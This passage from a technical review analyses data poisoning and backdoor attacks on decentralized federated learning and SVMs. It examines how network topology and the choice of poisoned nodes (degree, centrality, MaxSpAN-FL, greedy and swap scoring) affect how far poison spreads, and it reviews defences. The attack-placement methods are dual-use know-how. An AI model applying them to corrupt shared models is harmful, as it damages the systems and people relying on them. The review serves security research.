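The mathematics of the game raises a more serious problem. At the saddle point, all the nodes have the same $w$. If $C_a$ is small enough to ignore, the attacker's best shift at each poisoned node has length $\sqrt{C_\delta}$ and points along $w$. Substituting this into the game and dividing by $V$ leaves the learner with

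$$\min_{w,b} \; \tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C_l \sum_{\text{all samples}} \big[1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big]_+ + \frac{V_a^2}{V}\, C_l \sqrt{C_\delta}\; \|w\| .$$

The attack has become an extra penalty on the length of $w$, which pushes the classifier toward ignoring its inputs. The penalty depends on the number of nodes, the number of poisoned nodes and the budget, but not on the links or on which nodes are poisoned, and including $C_a$ doesn't change that. All four attacks on the star and the line should therefore lead to the same weights if the pooled samples are the same. On Rand, however, the measured errors ranged from 28% to 43%.

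The differences must come from the way the algorithm runs. The nodes may not yet have agreed on a line when training stopped. This fits the 2017 paper, where Zhang and Zhu attacked one of three nodes and found a much higher error there than at the other two. Nodes with the same line would have had nearly the same error, since their test samples came from the same source. Alternatively, the runs may have ended with different values of $b$, because only $w$ is unique at the saddle point.

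The alternation between learner and attacker may also fail to settle. Zhang and Zhu prove that the learner's steps converge against a fixed attack, but their argument for the case where both sides keep responding is only a few lines long. In many games, players who take turns giving their best response end up cycling. Here the attacker's best shift follows the current $w$, so a large shift can push $w$ past zero, after which the attacker reverses direction. Zhang and Zhu judged convergence by a 40-round moving average of the error, which can stay level while the classifiers still fluctuate.

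This resembles the linear model of spread in the previous section, where the links mainly determined how soon the poison arrived. The SVM experiments are best read as evidence about training before it reaches its final state. This evidence is still useful because a network that keeps receiving new data may never reach that state.

The formula also suggests a different reason why small networks appear safer. When the attacker holds all $V$ nodes and divides a total budget $B$ equally, each node gets $B/V$, and the penalty on $\|w\|$ is $C_l\sqrt{VB}$. Going from one node to six multiplies this penalty by about 2.4, because the budget limits squared lengths, so several short shifts can add up to more than one long one. This advantage disappears in the original game, where the attacker can spread the budget over individual samples. The total possible shift then depends on the number of samples,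 which was 180 in every network. The finding that networks with fewer nodes are safer may therefore result from the simplified budget.

In an experiment in the 2017 paper, an attacker with a total budget of $2 \times 10^8$ did more damage by dividing it equally between two well-connected nodes than by dividing it unequally or putting it all on one. The same formula gives a penalty 2.8 times as large for an equal division as for concentrating the budget on one node, wherever the two nodes are.

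### More samples, and recovery after the attack

Zhang and Zhu also varied the number of samples at the poisoned node. In a fully connected network of three nodes, the attacker controlled one and the other two had 50 training samples each. When the attacker's node had 100 samples instead of 50, the error under attack fell from 37.8% to 33.7% on Spam and from 36.1% to 31.5% on MNIST.

Part of the gain on MNIST came from the additional samples reducing the error even without an attack, from 18.5% to 15.7%. The damage from the attack fell only from 17.6 to 15.8 points. On Spam, where the error without an attack barely changed, the damage fell from 21.7 to 17.7 points. The rest of the gain depends on the attacker's fixed budget, because doubling the samples doubles the clean data at the node without increasing the total change the attacker can make. An attacker who can corrupt a fixed share of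 a node's data would not be limited in this way.

In a similar test on the six-node ring, extra samples helped more at the poisoned node than at honest ones. An operator who doesn't know which node is poisoned can't use this result directly.

In a fully connected network of six nodes, the SVM's error rose quickly when the attacker started changing inputs at one node, and slowly returned to normal after the attacker stopped. The attack's start time made little difference to the eventual error. Neural networks can retain a backdoor through long periods of honest training. An SVM has less opportunity to do so, because once the inputs are no longer altered, its training problem again has the original best $w$, regardless of what the nodes learned during the attack.

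### Flipping labels instead of inputs

In a separate game, the attacker may flip up to $Q$ labels at each poisoned node, and its objective penalizes each flip. Zhang and Zhu introduced this game in *A game-theoretic analysis of label flipping attacks on distributed support vector machines* and developed it further in *Security of Distributed Machine Learning* (2020). The two sides again take turns. The attacker chooses the flips that most increase the learner's loss, and the nodes then retrain with the new labels.

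An attacker who flips labels starts with the samples that lie deepest inside their own class, because flipping those labels raises the hinge loss most. Let $s = y(w \cdot x + b)$, which is large when the classifier is confidently right. Flipping the label changes the loss from $[1-s]_+$ to $[1+s]_+$. At $s = 0.5$ the loss rises by 1, from 0.5 to 1.5, and at $s = 3$ it rises by 4, from 0 to 4.

Zhang and Zhu tested this on six fully connected nodes with 40 training samples each, drawn from two clouds centred at (1, 1) and (2, 2). The clouds overlap so much that even the best possible line misclassifies 24% of the points. The strongest attack could flip 30 labels at each of four nodes, or half of all the labels in the network. Reducing the limit to 10 labels per node, or the number of poisoned nodes to one, lowered the error. Raising the cost parameter from 0.01 to 5 made the attack ineffective.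 When the attacker could flip enough labels, the error also rose at honest nodes, whose own labels were all correct.

The 2020 paper then used Spambase, a set of e-mails described by numerical features, to compare the two kinds of attack. Each network below had 240 training samples in total.

| Network | No attack | Flipped labels | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, fully connected | 10.6% | 29.4% | 39.3% |
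| 6 nodes in a ring | 11.6% | 32.3% | 42.2% |
| 12 nodes in a ring | 13.5% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The networks rank in the same order as in the 2018 results for both attacks. This gives the earlier finding some support, although it comes from the same researchers and the same basic algorithm. Part of the difference between networks was present without any attack, as the error on clean data was 2.9 points higher in the ring of twelve than in the fully connected network. If agreement were exact, the links would not affect the error. Compared with each network's error on clean data, flipped labels added 18.8 points in the fully connected network and 21.5 in the ring of twelve.

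Changed inputs did more damage than flipped labels in every network, but this doesn't show that they are more dangerous in general. The budget for flipping labels is a number of labels, while the budget for changing inputs is a distance, so the two attacks can't be set to equal strength.

### How far do the results carry over?

A subtler attacker might produce a different ranking of networks. Zhang and Zhu justify a limited budget by arguing that large changes would be easy to detect, but the budget in their star and line experiments on Rand was $10^8$, which allows a combined shift of 10,000 at a node with 40 samples. Even spread evenly, that is 250 per sample, when the centres of the two classes are less than 3 apart, so anyone who plotted the node's data would notice the change.

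Zhang and Zhu also assume that the attacker knows the samples at every node, the algorithm and all the links, in order to cover the worst case. This gives an upper estimate of what an attacker with the same budget could do in their game, but it is less helpful for judging whether a real attacker could find the centre of a star network.

All the networks in these data-poisoning experiments had 12 nodes or fewer. One node in six is 17% of the network, far more than the 0.1% of phones that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. The nodes also drew their samples from the same dataset, so any honest node could help correct a poisoned neighbour. This is not true when the data are unevenly divided.

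A linear SVM is unusually sensitive to extreme samples. The hinge loss grows as a sample gets farther onto the wrong side of the line, and the line can only turn or move as a whole, so a single faraway sample can shift the entire boundary. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) reviews a proof by Manwani and Sastry that evenly spread random label flips can affect an SVM, even though they don't affect the best possible classifier.

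SVMs with curved boundaries may respond differently. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) tested label flips on single-machine SVMs with straight and curved boundaries, using five real datasets. It suggests that flips far from a curved boundary may have little effect, because the boundary can bend around a few distant samples and stay the same elsewhere. Zhang and Zhu's attacker prefers to flip these distant samples, so that attacker would need a different strategy against a more flexible classifier, and the network might respond differently too.

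## Does a better-connected network resist poison or spread it?

In the SVM experiments, networks with more links had slightly lower errors under attack. One possible reason is that when a node has more neighbours, honest models dilute a poisoned one more. A node that averages its own model equally with those of two neighbours gives each neighbour a third of the weight, while a node with nineteen neighbours gives each a twentieth. But more links could also make an attack worse, because they expose more nodes to the poisoned model and expose them sooner. On a ring, a poisoned node affects two others in the first exchange and two more in the second, while in a fully connected network it affects all the others in the first exchange.

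### Links mostly even out the poison

Suppose three of ten nodes are poisoned and each honest node averages its own model with those of two randomly chosen neighbours. An honest node has a 42% chance of having no poisoned neighbours, a 50% chance of having one and an 8% chance of having two. Poisoned models make up none, a third or two thirds of its average, respectively. With eight neighbours, they always make up either 22% or 33%.

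Averaged over all cases, an honest node takes 22% of its model from poisoned neighbours when it has two neighbours and 30% when it has eight. The share rises slightly because a node with more neighbours gives its own model less weight. The extra links also remove the extremes, so every honest node takes some of its model from poisoned neighbours, but none takes as much as two thirds.

Something similar holds over many rounds. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, model the spread of a backdoor like an epidemic:

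$$s(t+1) = (I - \Lambda)\,W s(t) + u .$$

Here $s(t)$ lists the backdoor's strength at each node, $W$ is the mixing matrix, and $u$ lists what the poisoned nodes add in each round. The matrix $\Lambda$ contains the fraction that honest training removes, which is $\lambda$ at honest nodes and zero at poisoned nodes. The earlier linear model did not include $\Lambda$.

The equation has a consequence for the network as a whole. Suppose the strengths have settled, every honest node removes the same fraction, and the columns of $W$ sum to 1. Averaging then leaves the total strength unchanged, so honest training must remove as much per round as the poisoned nodes add, a total of $U$. Since it removes the fraction $\lambda$ of what the honest nodes hold after averaging, they hold $U/\lambda$ at that point. After training, their total is

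$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,U .$$

The links do not appear in this expression. In this model they affect only how the total is divided among the nodes and how quickly it builds up. Nodes close to the source hold more than distant ones, and extra links reduce the difference.

Whether an even division is better depends on how a classifier responds to poison. Suppose ten honest nodes hold poison with a total strength of 2, and a node misclassifies marked images once its share exceeds 0.3. An even division gives each node 0.2, so none fails, while an uneven one may push several over the limit. If the total is 4, an even division gives each node 0.4 and all ten fail, while an uneven one may keep some below the limit. More links can therefore protect a network against weak poison but make strong poison more harmful. Pan and Tang found evidence of such a threshold in convolutional networks, where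 the attack success rate jumped as the calculated spread increased. In transformers, a type of neural network common in language models, the rate rose smoothly.

### Four meanings of "connectivity"

A network can be better connected in several ways. It can have a higher average degree, a more even distribution of links, or shorter distances between nodes. It can also have better honest connectivity, which means that the honest nodes remain connected to one another if the poisoned ones are removed. Three networks of ten nodes show how these properties can diverge:

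| | Ring | Star | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average degree | 2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Individual degrees | all 2 | one 9, the rest 1 | all 9 |
| Greatest distance | 5 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Honest nodes without the poisoned ones | can split if two or more are poisoned | all isolated if the centre is poisoned | always connected |

The ring and the star have almost the same number of links. The star has shorter distances, but it depends on a single node.

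Under data poisoning, a poisoned node still averages the models it receives, so it can pass on what honest nodes have learned. Connections between honest nodes therefore matter most when those nodes reject suspicious models, and some robust aggregators depend on these connections. Biswas and colleagues tested Argus, a defence in which neighbours check suspicious models together, on a network of 16 nodes, including four attackers. Each node had three neighbours. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 72.4%. In one run with Argus, it reached 48.5% at two honest nodes that had too few honest neighbours to check with, compared with an average of 5.7% at the others. Every node had the same degree, so average degree and evenness cannot explain this difference.

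### Changing the number of links

*DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) compared ring, star and fully connected networks of ten nodes. The nodes held equal, evenly mixed shares of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. They trained for ten rounds, with three passes through the data in each. The researchers poisoned between 10% and 90% of the nodes and averaged the results from the honest ones. Fully connected networks behaved much like federated learning with a server, and the sparser networks usually did worse.

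In one test, poisoned nodes replaced all their labels at random. The researchers measured the result by the F1 score, which combines how many images of a class the classifier finds with how often its answers for that class are right. These are the scores on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging:

| Share of nodes poisoned | Fully connected | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 64.0% | 62.9% |
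| 30% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 1.8% when there are ten equally common classes, so the lowest figures mean total failure. The star network may have failed at 30% because its central node was among those poisoned.

The ring was about 9 points behind the fully connected network with one poisoned node and 8 points behind with three. Since the gap didn't grow with more poisoned nodes, it would probably exist without any attack. Each node in the ring exchanges models with only two others, so ten rounds give it little time to combine what all ten nodes have learned. A sparse network can therefore seem vulnerable to poison mainly because it learns slowly.

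Attack success rates are less open to this objection. Feng and colleagues put an X-shaped mark on training images already labelled 4, then tested whether the mark made the classifier answer 4 for other images. With one poisoned node in ten, success rates on the ring and the fully connected network differed by less than 2 points on all three datasets. With three, the backdoor's success rate was 4 to 11 points higher on the ring. But when the attack relabelled 7s as 4s, again with three poisoned nodes, it was less successful on the ring than on the fully connected network for two of the three datasets.

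Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage of dense networks to dilution, but their results with nine poisoned nodes do not fit this explanation. Only one node was then honest, so no other honest model could help dilute the poison. If nodes average equally, the honest node gives its own model a weight of one third on the ring and one tenth in the fully connected network. Yet both attacks were more successful on the ring on every dataset, by 7 to 19 points. Perhaps averaging nine differently trained poisoned models blurs what they learned more than averaging two does.

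A further test varied density within one family of graphs, random small-world networks, which are rings with some links redirected at random. The nodes had an average of 2, 4, 6 or 8 neighbours. Networks averaging eight neighbours per node withstood the three untargeted attacks best, and those averaging two did worst. Targeted attacks also succeeded more often in sparser networks, although density made little difference to the backdoor once more than half the nodes were poisoned. This is a better test of average degree than comparing a ring with a star. But in a network of ten nodes, a node with eight neighbours is linked to all but one of the others, so distance and honest connectivity changed too.

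The backdoor that Sakarvadia and colleagues studied instead spread further in networks with more links, as the average degree rose from about 2 to 5.5. The results probably disagree mainly because the number of poisoned nodes differed. Sakarvadia and colleagues used only one, so many nodes in a sparse network were far from it, and their score gave more weight to early arrival. With three poisoned nodes on a ring of ten, no honest node is more than four steps from one and most are closer, so distance offers little protection and the share of a node's neighbours that are poisoned matters more.

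Their finding that tight communities slow the spread is harder to interpret. To make the communities less separate, the researchers raised the probability of a link between nodes in different communities from 0.009 to 0.9. If the three communities were equal in size, this also raised the average degree from about 5 to 25. The backdoor may have spread better because the network had almost five times as many links, rather than because the communities were less separate.

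### Even and uneven networks

A fair comparison of differently shaped networks requires about the same average degree in each. Gabrielli and Tolomei compared six kinds of network in 2026, each with 50 nodes and an average degree of roughly four to five. They poisoned five nodes, mixed the data evenly, and trained for 30 rounds. The table shows the average success rate of a white-square backdoor at the honest nodes, first with the poisoned nodes placed at random and then with the most harmful placement they tested.

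| Network | Random placement | Most harmful placement |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten tight groups | 38.6% | 44.6% |
| Ten tight groups with more links between them | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| Each node linked to those nearby | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Communities with uneven degrees | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| A few large hubs ("scale-free") | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Dense core and sparse periphery | 17.0% | 60.6% |

Uneven degrees protected a network under random placement but made it more vulnerable to an attacker who could choose the nodes. The first two networks, which have the most even degrees, did worst in the first case and best in the second. The random-placement figures are uncertain, because they are averages of five runs with 95% intervals of up to ±10 points, but the gap between the first two networks and the last is large.

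The Metropolis weights help explain the reversal. Suppose an ordinary node in a scale-free network has two neighbours, both hubs of degree 15. Each hub gives it a weight of 1/16, so only an eighth of any change to its model reaches the others in one exchange. A typical node in the ring of groups passes on about three quarters. A randomly chosen node in the scale-free network is likely to be an ordinary one, so its poison is likely to spread slowly. A hub of degree 15 can pass on up to 15/16 of a change, and it reaches 15 nodes in one exchange.

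Comparing the first two networks gives some idea of the effect of distance. Both consist of ten fully connected groups of five. In the ring, the farthest group is five groups away, while extra links in the other network reduce this to three. The backdoor did slightly better with the shorter distances, but the difference was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. With five poisoned nodes among ten groups, few honest nodes in either network were far from every poisoned node.

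An untargeted attack produced smaller differences. The most harmful placement lowered accuracy by 20.5 to 21.3 points in all six networks, compared with 13.1 to 19.8 points under random placement. However, this attack added the large fixed vector described earlier, so it was model poisoning.

*Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) also compared even and uneven networks under model poisoning. The 128 nodes used robust aggregators, and the attackers sent random parameters. With 30% of the nodes poisoned at random, accuracy under Krum fell from 95% to 87% in both a small-world and a scale-free network. When the attackers controlled the best-connected 25% of nodes in the scale-free network, accuracy fell to 5%, even though that network had several times as many links per node as the small-world one.

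### Gossip learning on five kinds of graph

Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, tested larger networks of 100 or 150 nodes, with up to 30% of them poisoned. In gossip learning, each node sends its model to a neighbour from time to time, and the neighbour merges it with its own. The nodes do not all exchange models in one step. In the version Pham and colleagues used, a node can also send a model in response to one it receives, and a token system limits the number of messages.

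Every node had 250 evenly mixed MNIST images and trained a softmax regression. Poisoned nodes put a nine-pixel mark on 20% of their images and relabelled them as 0. The networks were:

- a network in which each node can send to 20 others
- a random network with exactly 20 two-way links per node
- a small-world network with an average of 20 neighbours
- a random network with an average of about 10 neighbours
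- a Zipf network, in which most nodes have very few neighbours and a few have many

With randomly placed attackers, the first network was the most sensitive to the backdoor and the small-world network was the most resilient, although both have about 20 links per node. The network with half as many links per node fell between them in sensitivity. Average degree therefore explains little of the difference among these four networks.

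The share of the model sent in each message mattered more. Nodes can divide the parameters into $S$ partitions and send one at random instead of the whole model. When they sent whole models ($S = 1$), and sometimes with $S = 4$, the backdoor spread strongly and honest nodes also became worse at classifying ordinary digits. With more partitions, ordinary accuracy stayed close to normal, and honest nodes gave the attacker's label to 10% to 20% of marked images, which was still 10 to 20 times as many as without an attack.

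Pham and colleagues suggest that using many partitions helps because honest nodes then receive the parameters that respond to the mark less often. But honest nodes also receive every other parameter less often, so the benefit may come largely from slower exchange. In the Zipf network with randomly placed attackers, more partitions sometimes made the backdoor worse.

The choice of which nodes to poison mattered most in the Zipf network. With 45 attackers among 150 nodes, moving them from random positions to the highest-degree ones changed the backdoor's success by an average of 48 points in the Zipf network and 1 point in the small-world network. It also changed accuracy on ordinary digits by 38 points in the Zipf network and 6 in the small-world network, which a backdoor attacker would want to avoid because someone might notice. The Zipf network was more uneven and much sparser than the others,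 so this comparison cannot separate the effects of these two properties. Gabrielli and Tolomei's results suggest that unevenness alone can have a large effect.

In another set of runs, each node had only a 20% chance of being online in any round. If nodes go offline independently, both ends of a link are online in only 4% of rounds. Honest nodes learned more slowly, but the final results were close to those with every node online, except when nodes sent whole models, where going offline weakened the attack. The results were probably similar because poisoned nodes were offline just as often, which slowed both honest learning and the poison. An attacker who kept the poisoned nodes online all the time might do better, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

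In the Zipf network with intermittent connections, five poisoned nodes had almost no effect, even in the positions with the most connections. Forty poisoned nodes in random positions did about 5% more harm than 20 in the positions with the most connections.

### Vehicles that train alone or together

The simplest way to vary connectivity is to compare nodes that exchange models with nodes that don't. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in simulated traffic, where 100 vehicles classified safety messages from other vehicles as normal or as part of a flooding attack. Of these vehicles, 94 had data, with between 86 and 2,514 training messages each. Links appeared and disappeared as the vehicles moved.

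Without poison, vehicles that trained alone averaged 68.1% accuracy, and the worst reached 47.2%. When they exchanged models with vehicles in range, the average rose to 80.0% and the minimum to 70.4%. Among networked vehicles, accuracy correlated more strongly with the size of the connected group a vehicle belonged to over time (0.58) than with its number of direct links (0.46).

The researchers then flipped labels at the 25, 47 or 70 vehicles that had been most accurate when training alone. They flipped each label with a probability between 0.25 and 1.

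| Poisoned vehicles | 25% of labels flipped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 47 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| 70 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 53.1% |

By comparison, vehicles that trained alone on clean data reached 68.1% accuracy. An honest vehicle could expect roughly the same if it left the network, since poison at other vehicles could not affect it. By this measure, staying connected was still worthwhile when 25 vehicles had all their labels flipped, but not when 47 did. The comparison is approximate because the network averages include the poisoned vehicles, which may have done worse than the honest ones.

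Demir and colleagues also simulated radio jamming that cut links, in some cases jamming the same vehicles that they had poisoned. With half the labels flipped at the best-connected vehicles, jamming those vehicles lowered average accuracy by a further 0.5 to 1.7 points. With every label flipped, it raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.4 points, presumably because the jammed vehicles then had less influence on the others. In this network, links to the poisoned vehicles therefore did more harm than good only when all the labels were wrong.

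*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) tested targeted attacks on the same data and concluded that networked learning is more resilient. In the backdoor attack, poisoned vehicles changed the sender's position in some malicious messages to (0, 0) and labelled those messages as normal. When a vehicle trained alone, altering 10% of its samples gave the backdoor a 94% success rate. In the network, the average success rate was only slightly more than 20% with ten poisoned vehicles, and it took 70 to reach 90%.

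These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 94% is the rate at the poisoned vehicle itself, while the network figures are averages over all vehicles, most of which were honest when there were ten attackers. If ten of 94 isolated vehicles had a rate of 94% and the rest stayed at the 1.5% measured without an attack, the average would be 11%, about half the rate in the network. With 70 poisoned vehicles it would be 70%, compared with 90% in the network. So the links seem to have increased the total damage. They may well have reduced it at the poisoned vehicles, where honest models diluted the backdoor, while increasing it everywhere else.

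Flipping labels from malicious to normal gives a similar result. When every malicious label at the 25 best-connected vehicles was flipped, the network missed 55% of malicious messages on average. The same calculation for isolated vehicles gives 44%. Both calculations are rough because they rely on the results of a single isolated vehicle.

Demir and colleagues then tried two defences that inspect the training samples before each vehicle uses them. To catch flipped labels, they divided a vehicle's messages into two clusters and flagged any labelled "normal" that lay closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. In one test, this caught 78% of the flipped labels but also flagged 27% of the messages that really were normal. To counter the backdoor, they removed messages whose positions were unusually far from the median. The first defence improved the detection of malicious messages by an average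 of 23%, and the second by 38%. Both defences, like any inspection of samples, depend on the owner being honest.

### What else changed in each comparison

Adding a link can only shorten distances or leave them unchanged, so it is difficult to vary average degree alone. The comparisons described above differ in how well they isolate one property:

| Comparison | Property of interest | What else changed | Result |
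|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, ring or star against full network | Average degree | Distance, honest connectivity and, for the star, evenness | Denser network usually safer |
| Feng and colleagues, small-world networks | Average degree | Distance, honest connectivity | Denser network safer |
| Sakarvadia and colleagues, more links per node | Average degree | Distance, size of hubs | Backdoor from one node spread further |
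| Sakarvadia and colleagues, separate communities | Separation of communities | Average degree | Backdoor spread further with more links between communities |
| Gabrielli and Tolomei, six networks | Evenness | Distance and grouping, with average degree roughly fixed | Even network worse for random attackers, better for chosen ones |
| Pham and colleagues, Zipf against other networks | Evenness | Average degree | Zipf network much more sensitive to poisoned hubs |
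| Demir and colleagues, isolated against networked | Presence of links | One vehicle's rate compared with an average over all | Links seem to help, until both are measured the same way |

The attacker's aim explains part of the disagreement, because honest training usually undoes flipped labels faster than it removes a backdoor. In Pan and Tang's model, if honest training removes half of the poison each round, the total poison at the honest nodes settles at the amount the attackers add in one round. If it removes only 5%, the total settles at 19 times that amount, and much more of the poison reaches distant nodes.

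The length of training also matters when poison fades slowly. If it fades by 5% per round, it needs at least 14 rounds to build up to half its final total. The experiments in *DART* lasted 10 rounds, those of Gabrielli and Tolomei 30, and those in the second vehicle paper 201. The shorter experiments therefore probably make distance look more protective than it is.

The vehicle studies were also the only ones here in which the honest nodes' data differed naturally. In the experiments on evenly mixed data, every honest neighbour had examples of the class under attack, so those experiments probably overstate how much extra links help against flipped labels.

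## Does it matter which nodes are poisoned?

With a central server, an attacker gains nothing from a node's position, because each node is effectively one step from all the others. In the linear model of spread described earlier, any five poisoned nodes out of 50 add a tenth of a push to every honest node's exposure in each round. The choice of nodes can still matter because federated averaging gives more weight to nodes with more samples, and because an attacker who wants to relabel 7s needs a node that has 7s.

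In a sparse network without a server, a node's position matters too. Poison from a well-connected node can reach most of the network within a few exchanges, while poison from a remote node may reach only a small part of it before training ends. An attacker who can compromise only a few nodes therefore has to choose which ones.

### Central nodes can overlap

Network scientists measure a node's importance, or centrality, in several ways. Besides degree and betweenness (the number of shortest paths through a node), they use eigenvector centrality, which gives each node a score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a link to an important node counts for more.

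These measures rate each node separately, which is a drawback for an attacker who wants to poison several. Suppose two hubs, H and K, have the same four neighbours. A smaller hub, M, is linked to one of those four and to two nodes that have no other links. Poison from H and K reaches four honest nodes in the first exchange. Poison from H and M reaches six, although M has fewer links than K.

With Metropolis weights, the combined exposure of the honest nodes after one round is 1.60 pushes if the attacker holds H and K, the two larger hubs, and 1.55 if the attacker holds H and M. After two rounds, it is 2.88 with H and K and 3.00 with H and M. H and K produce less exposure by then because their shared neighbours pass some of H's poison to K and some of K's to H, where it doesn't add to the honest nodes' exposure.

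### Well-placed backdoors get a head start

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of choosing which nodes to poison, including random choice, degree and PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. "Peer-to-peer" means learning without a server. In a network with two-way links, PageRank is nearly proportional to degree, so the two measures usually pick similar nodes.

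They also used effective network size, which reduces a node's degree if its neighbours have links to one another. For a node with $d$ neighbours and $t$ links among those neighbours, it is

$$d - \frac{2t}{d} .$$

A node with six neighbours has an effective network size of 6 if none of them are linked to each other, and 1 if all of them are. Nodes with a high score often bridge separate parts of the network. The last measure, the clustering coefficient, is the share of pairs of neighbours that are linked. It is high for nodes in tightly knit neighbourhoods, which have a low effective network size for their degree.

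The main experiment trained 60 nodes on EMNIST digits in a small-world network, where each node had 12 neighbours on average. The attacker controlled three of the nodes. These poisoned nodes marked half of their images, made five passes through their data per round and multiplied their updates by ten, so the attack combined data poisoning with model poisoning.

Syros and colleagues compared the backdoors' success when the classifiers reached the same accuracy on ordinary digits. At 90% and 93% accuracy, choosing nodes by degree, PageRank or effective network size made the backdoor about twice as successful as choosing them at random. At 97%, the backdoor was highly successful with every method. This agrees with the linear model, in which position mainly determines how soon the poison arrives. Spreading the poison sooner can still help the attacker, because an operator may stop training once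 accuracy is good enough.

The small-world network probably limited the benefit of poisoning well-placed nodes, because its nodes have similar degrees and no two are more than three steps apart. The researchers also compared it with a random and a scale-free network, choosing the poisoned nodes by PageRank each time. They found the scale-free network the most vulnerable and attributed this to its hubs. But it also had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world network and 166 in the random one, so the hubs may not be the only reason.

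### Spreading the poisoned nodes apart

In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues treat eigenvector centrality as the obvious measure for choosing which nodes to poison. They had used it as a baseline in a shorter conference version, *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (2023), because it reflects a node's relation to its neighbours and to the whole network. Their own method, MaxSpAN-FL, instead tries to keep the poisoned nodes far apart.

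MaxSpAN-FL first gives every node a region made up of the nodes closest to it. The size of a region is the number of nodes in the network divided by the number of attackers, so with 25 nodes and five attackers each region has about five nodes. The method picks the first node to poison at random, then repeatedly adds the node whose region overlaps least with the regions already taken. In a second version, each chosen position may then "hop" to the neighbour with the highest eigenvector centrality, possibly several times. This moves the attackers toward locally important nodes while keeping them in different parts of the network.

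The poisoned nodes kept their labels but altered their inputs with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Some runs used amounts of 500 or 1,000, which exceed a pixel's full range even on a 0 to 255 scale. The poisoned nodes also did not use their neighbours' models, so the attack was stronger than data poisoning alone.

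Piaseczny and colleagues trained classifiers on FashionMNIST in networks of 25 nodes, five of them poisoned, and averaged the results over 20 random networks of each type. The most damaging placement depended on the type of network. When each node was linked to those within a short distance, honest nodes ended with an accuracy of 20.6% under MaxSpAN-FL, 19.9% with hopping, 21.4% with random placement and 34.3% with eigenvector centrality. Eigenvector centrality probably did the least damage because the most central nodes in such a network tend to cluster in its densest part.

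The order changed in sparse networks grown by preferential attachment, where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Choosing nodes by eigenvector centrality did the most damage there, leaving a final accuracy of 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for the hopping version and 21.1% for random placement. In random networks, where most nodes have similar positions, the choice of nodes made little difference.

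Most of these final accuracies are close together, but accuracy fell at different speeds. To account for speed, the researchers added up the accuracy lost over all rounds. By this measure, their methods beat random placement by 17.2% in the sparsest distance-based networks, but did slightly worse than it at medium density. Their largest reported gain, 678.6%, is for two attackers among 25 nodes. That gain is relative to the next most harmful placement, so it could be large only because that placement did very little damage.

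The paper also argues mathematically that choosing nodes by eigenvector centrality is suboptimal. It derives a lower limit on how far the attack moves the models and notes that choosing the most central nodes doesn't generally maximise this limit. But a placement that doesn't maximise the lower limit can still do the most damage. The proof also assumes that every node has the same degree. In a connected network of that kind, all nodes have the same eigenvector centrality, so the proof doesn't cover the networks where centrality could be used to choose between nodes. The experiments are better evidence, and they show that eigenvector centrality works poorly in some networks and well in others.

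### Scoring a set of nodes together

Gabrielli and Tolomei avoid choosing between central nodes and distant ones. Their score for a set of poisoned nodes is the average exposure of the honest nodes after $T$ rounds, from the linear model of spread. Since averaging preserves the total, $m$ poisoned nodes produce a total exposure of $mT$, and the score for a network of $n$ nodes can be written as

$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{n-m}\Big(mT - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}_B^\top W^t\, \mathbf{1}_B\Big) .$$

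The sum is the exposure at the poisoned nodes themselves, so the best set is the one whose members receive the least of the set's own poison. A hub with $d$ neighbours, all less connected than itself, keeps only $1/(1+d)$ of its own weight, so most of its poison passes to its neighbours immediately. If the poisoned nodes are far apart, little of one node's poison reaches another in the early rounds. The score therefore favours central nodes that are far apart.

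However, the score counts an honest node with an exposure of 2 as much as two honest nodes with an exposure of 1 each, even though more poison adds nothing at a node where the backdoor already works. The score may therefore underestimate how much overlap between poisoned nodes weakens an attack.

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five nodes out of 50. Testing one set properly would take several pairs of training runs, each pair with one run under attack and one without. The score requires no training, and Gabrielli and Tolomei use two shortcuts to avoid calculating it for every set. The greedy method adds one node at a time, always the one that raises the score most. The swap method starts from the greedy result and keeps exchanging a poisoned node for an honest one as long as this raises the score. The two methods gave almost the same results.

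Their experiments used the six networks of similar density described earlier, with five of 50 nodes poisoned, 30 rounds of training and five random seeds. In the backdoor test, the attacked nodes trained normally on poisoned data, except that they ignored one another's models. The accuracy test used model poisoning.

The contrast between random placement and the swap method was greatest in the network with a dense core and a sparse periphery, where the backdoor's success rate rose from 17.0% to 60.6% and the loss of accuracy from 13.1 to 20.8 points. The backdoor results for four of the networks show how the simpler methods compare:

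| Placement | Core and periphery | Scale-free | Nearby nodes linked | Ten groups with extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.0% | 19.7% | 32.3% | 41.4% |
| Degree | 50.4% | 49.6% | 29.3% | 39.1% |
| Betweenness | 54.2% | 47.7% | 19.6% | 31.6% |
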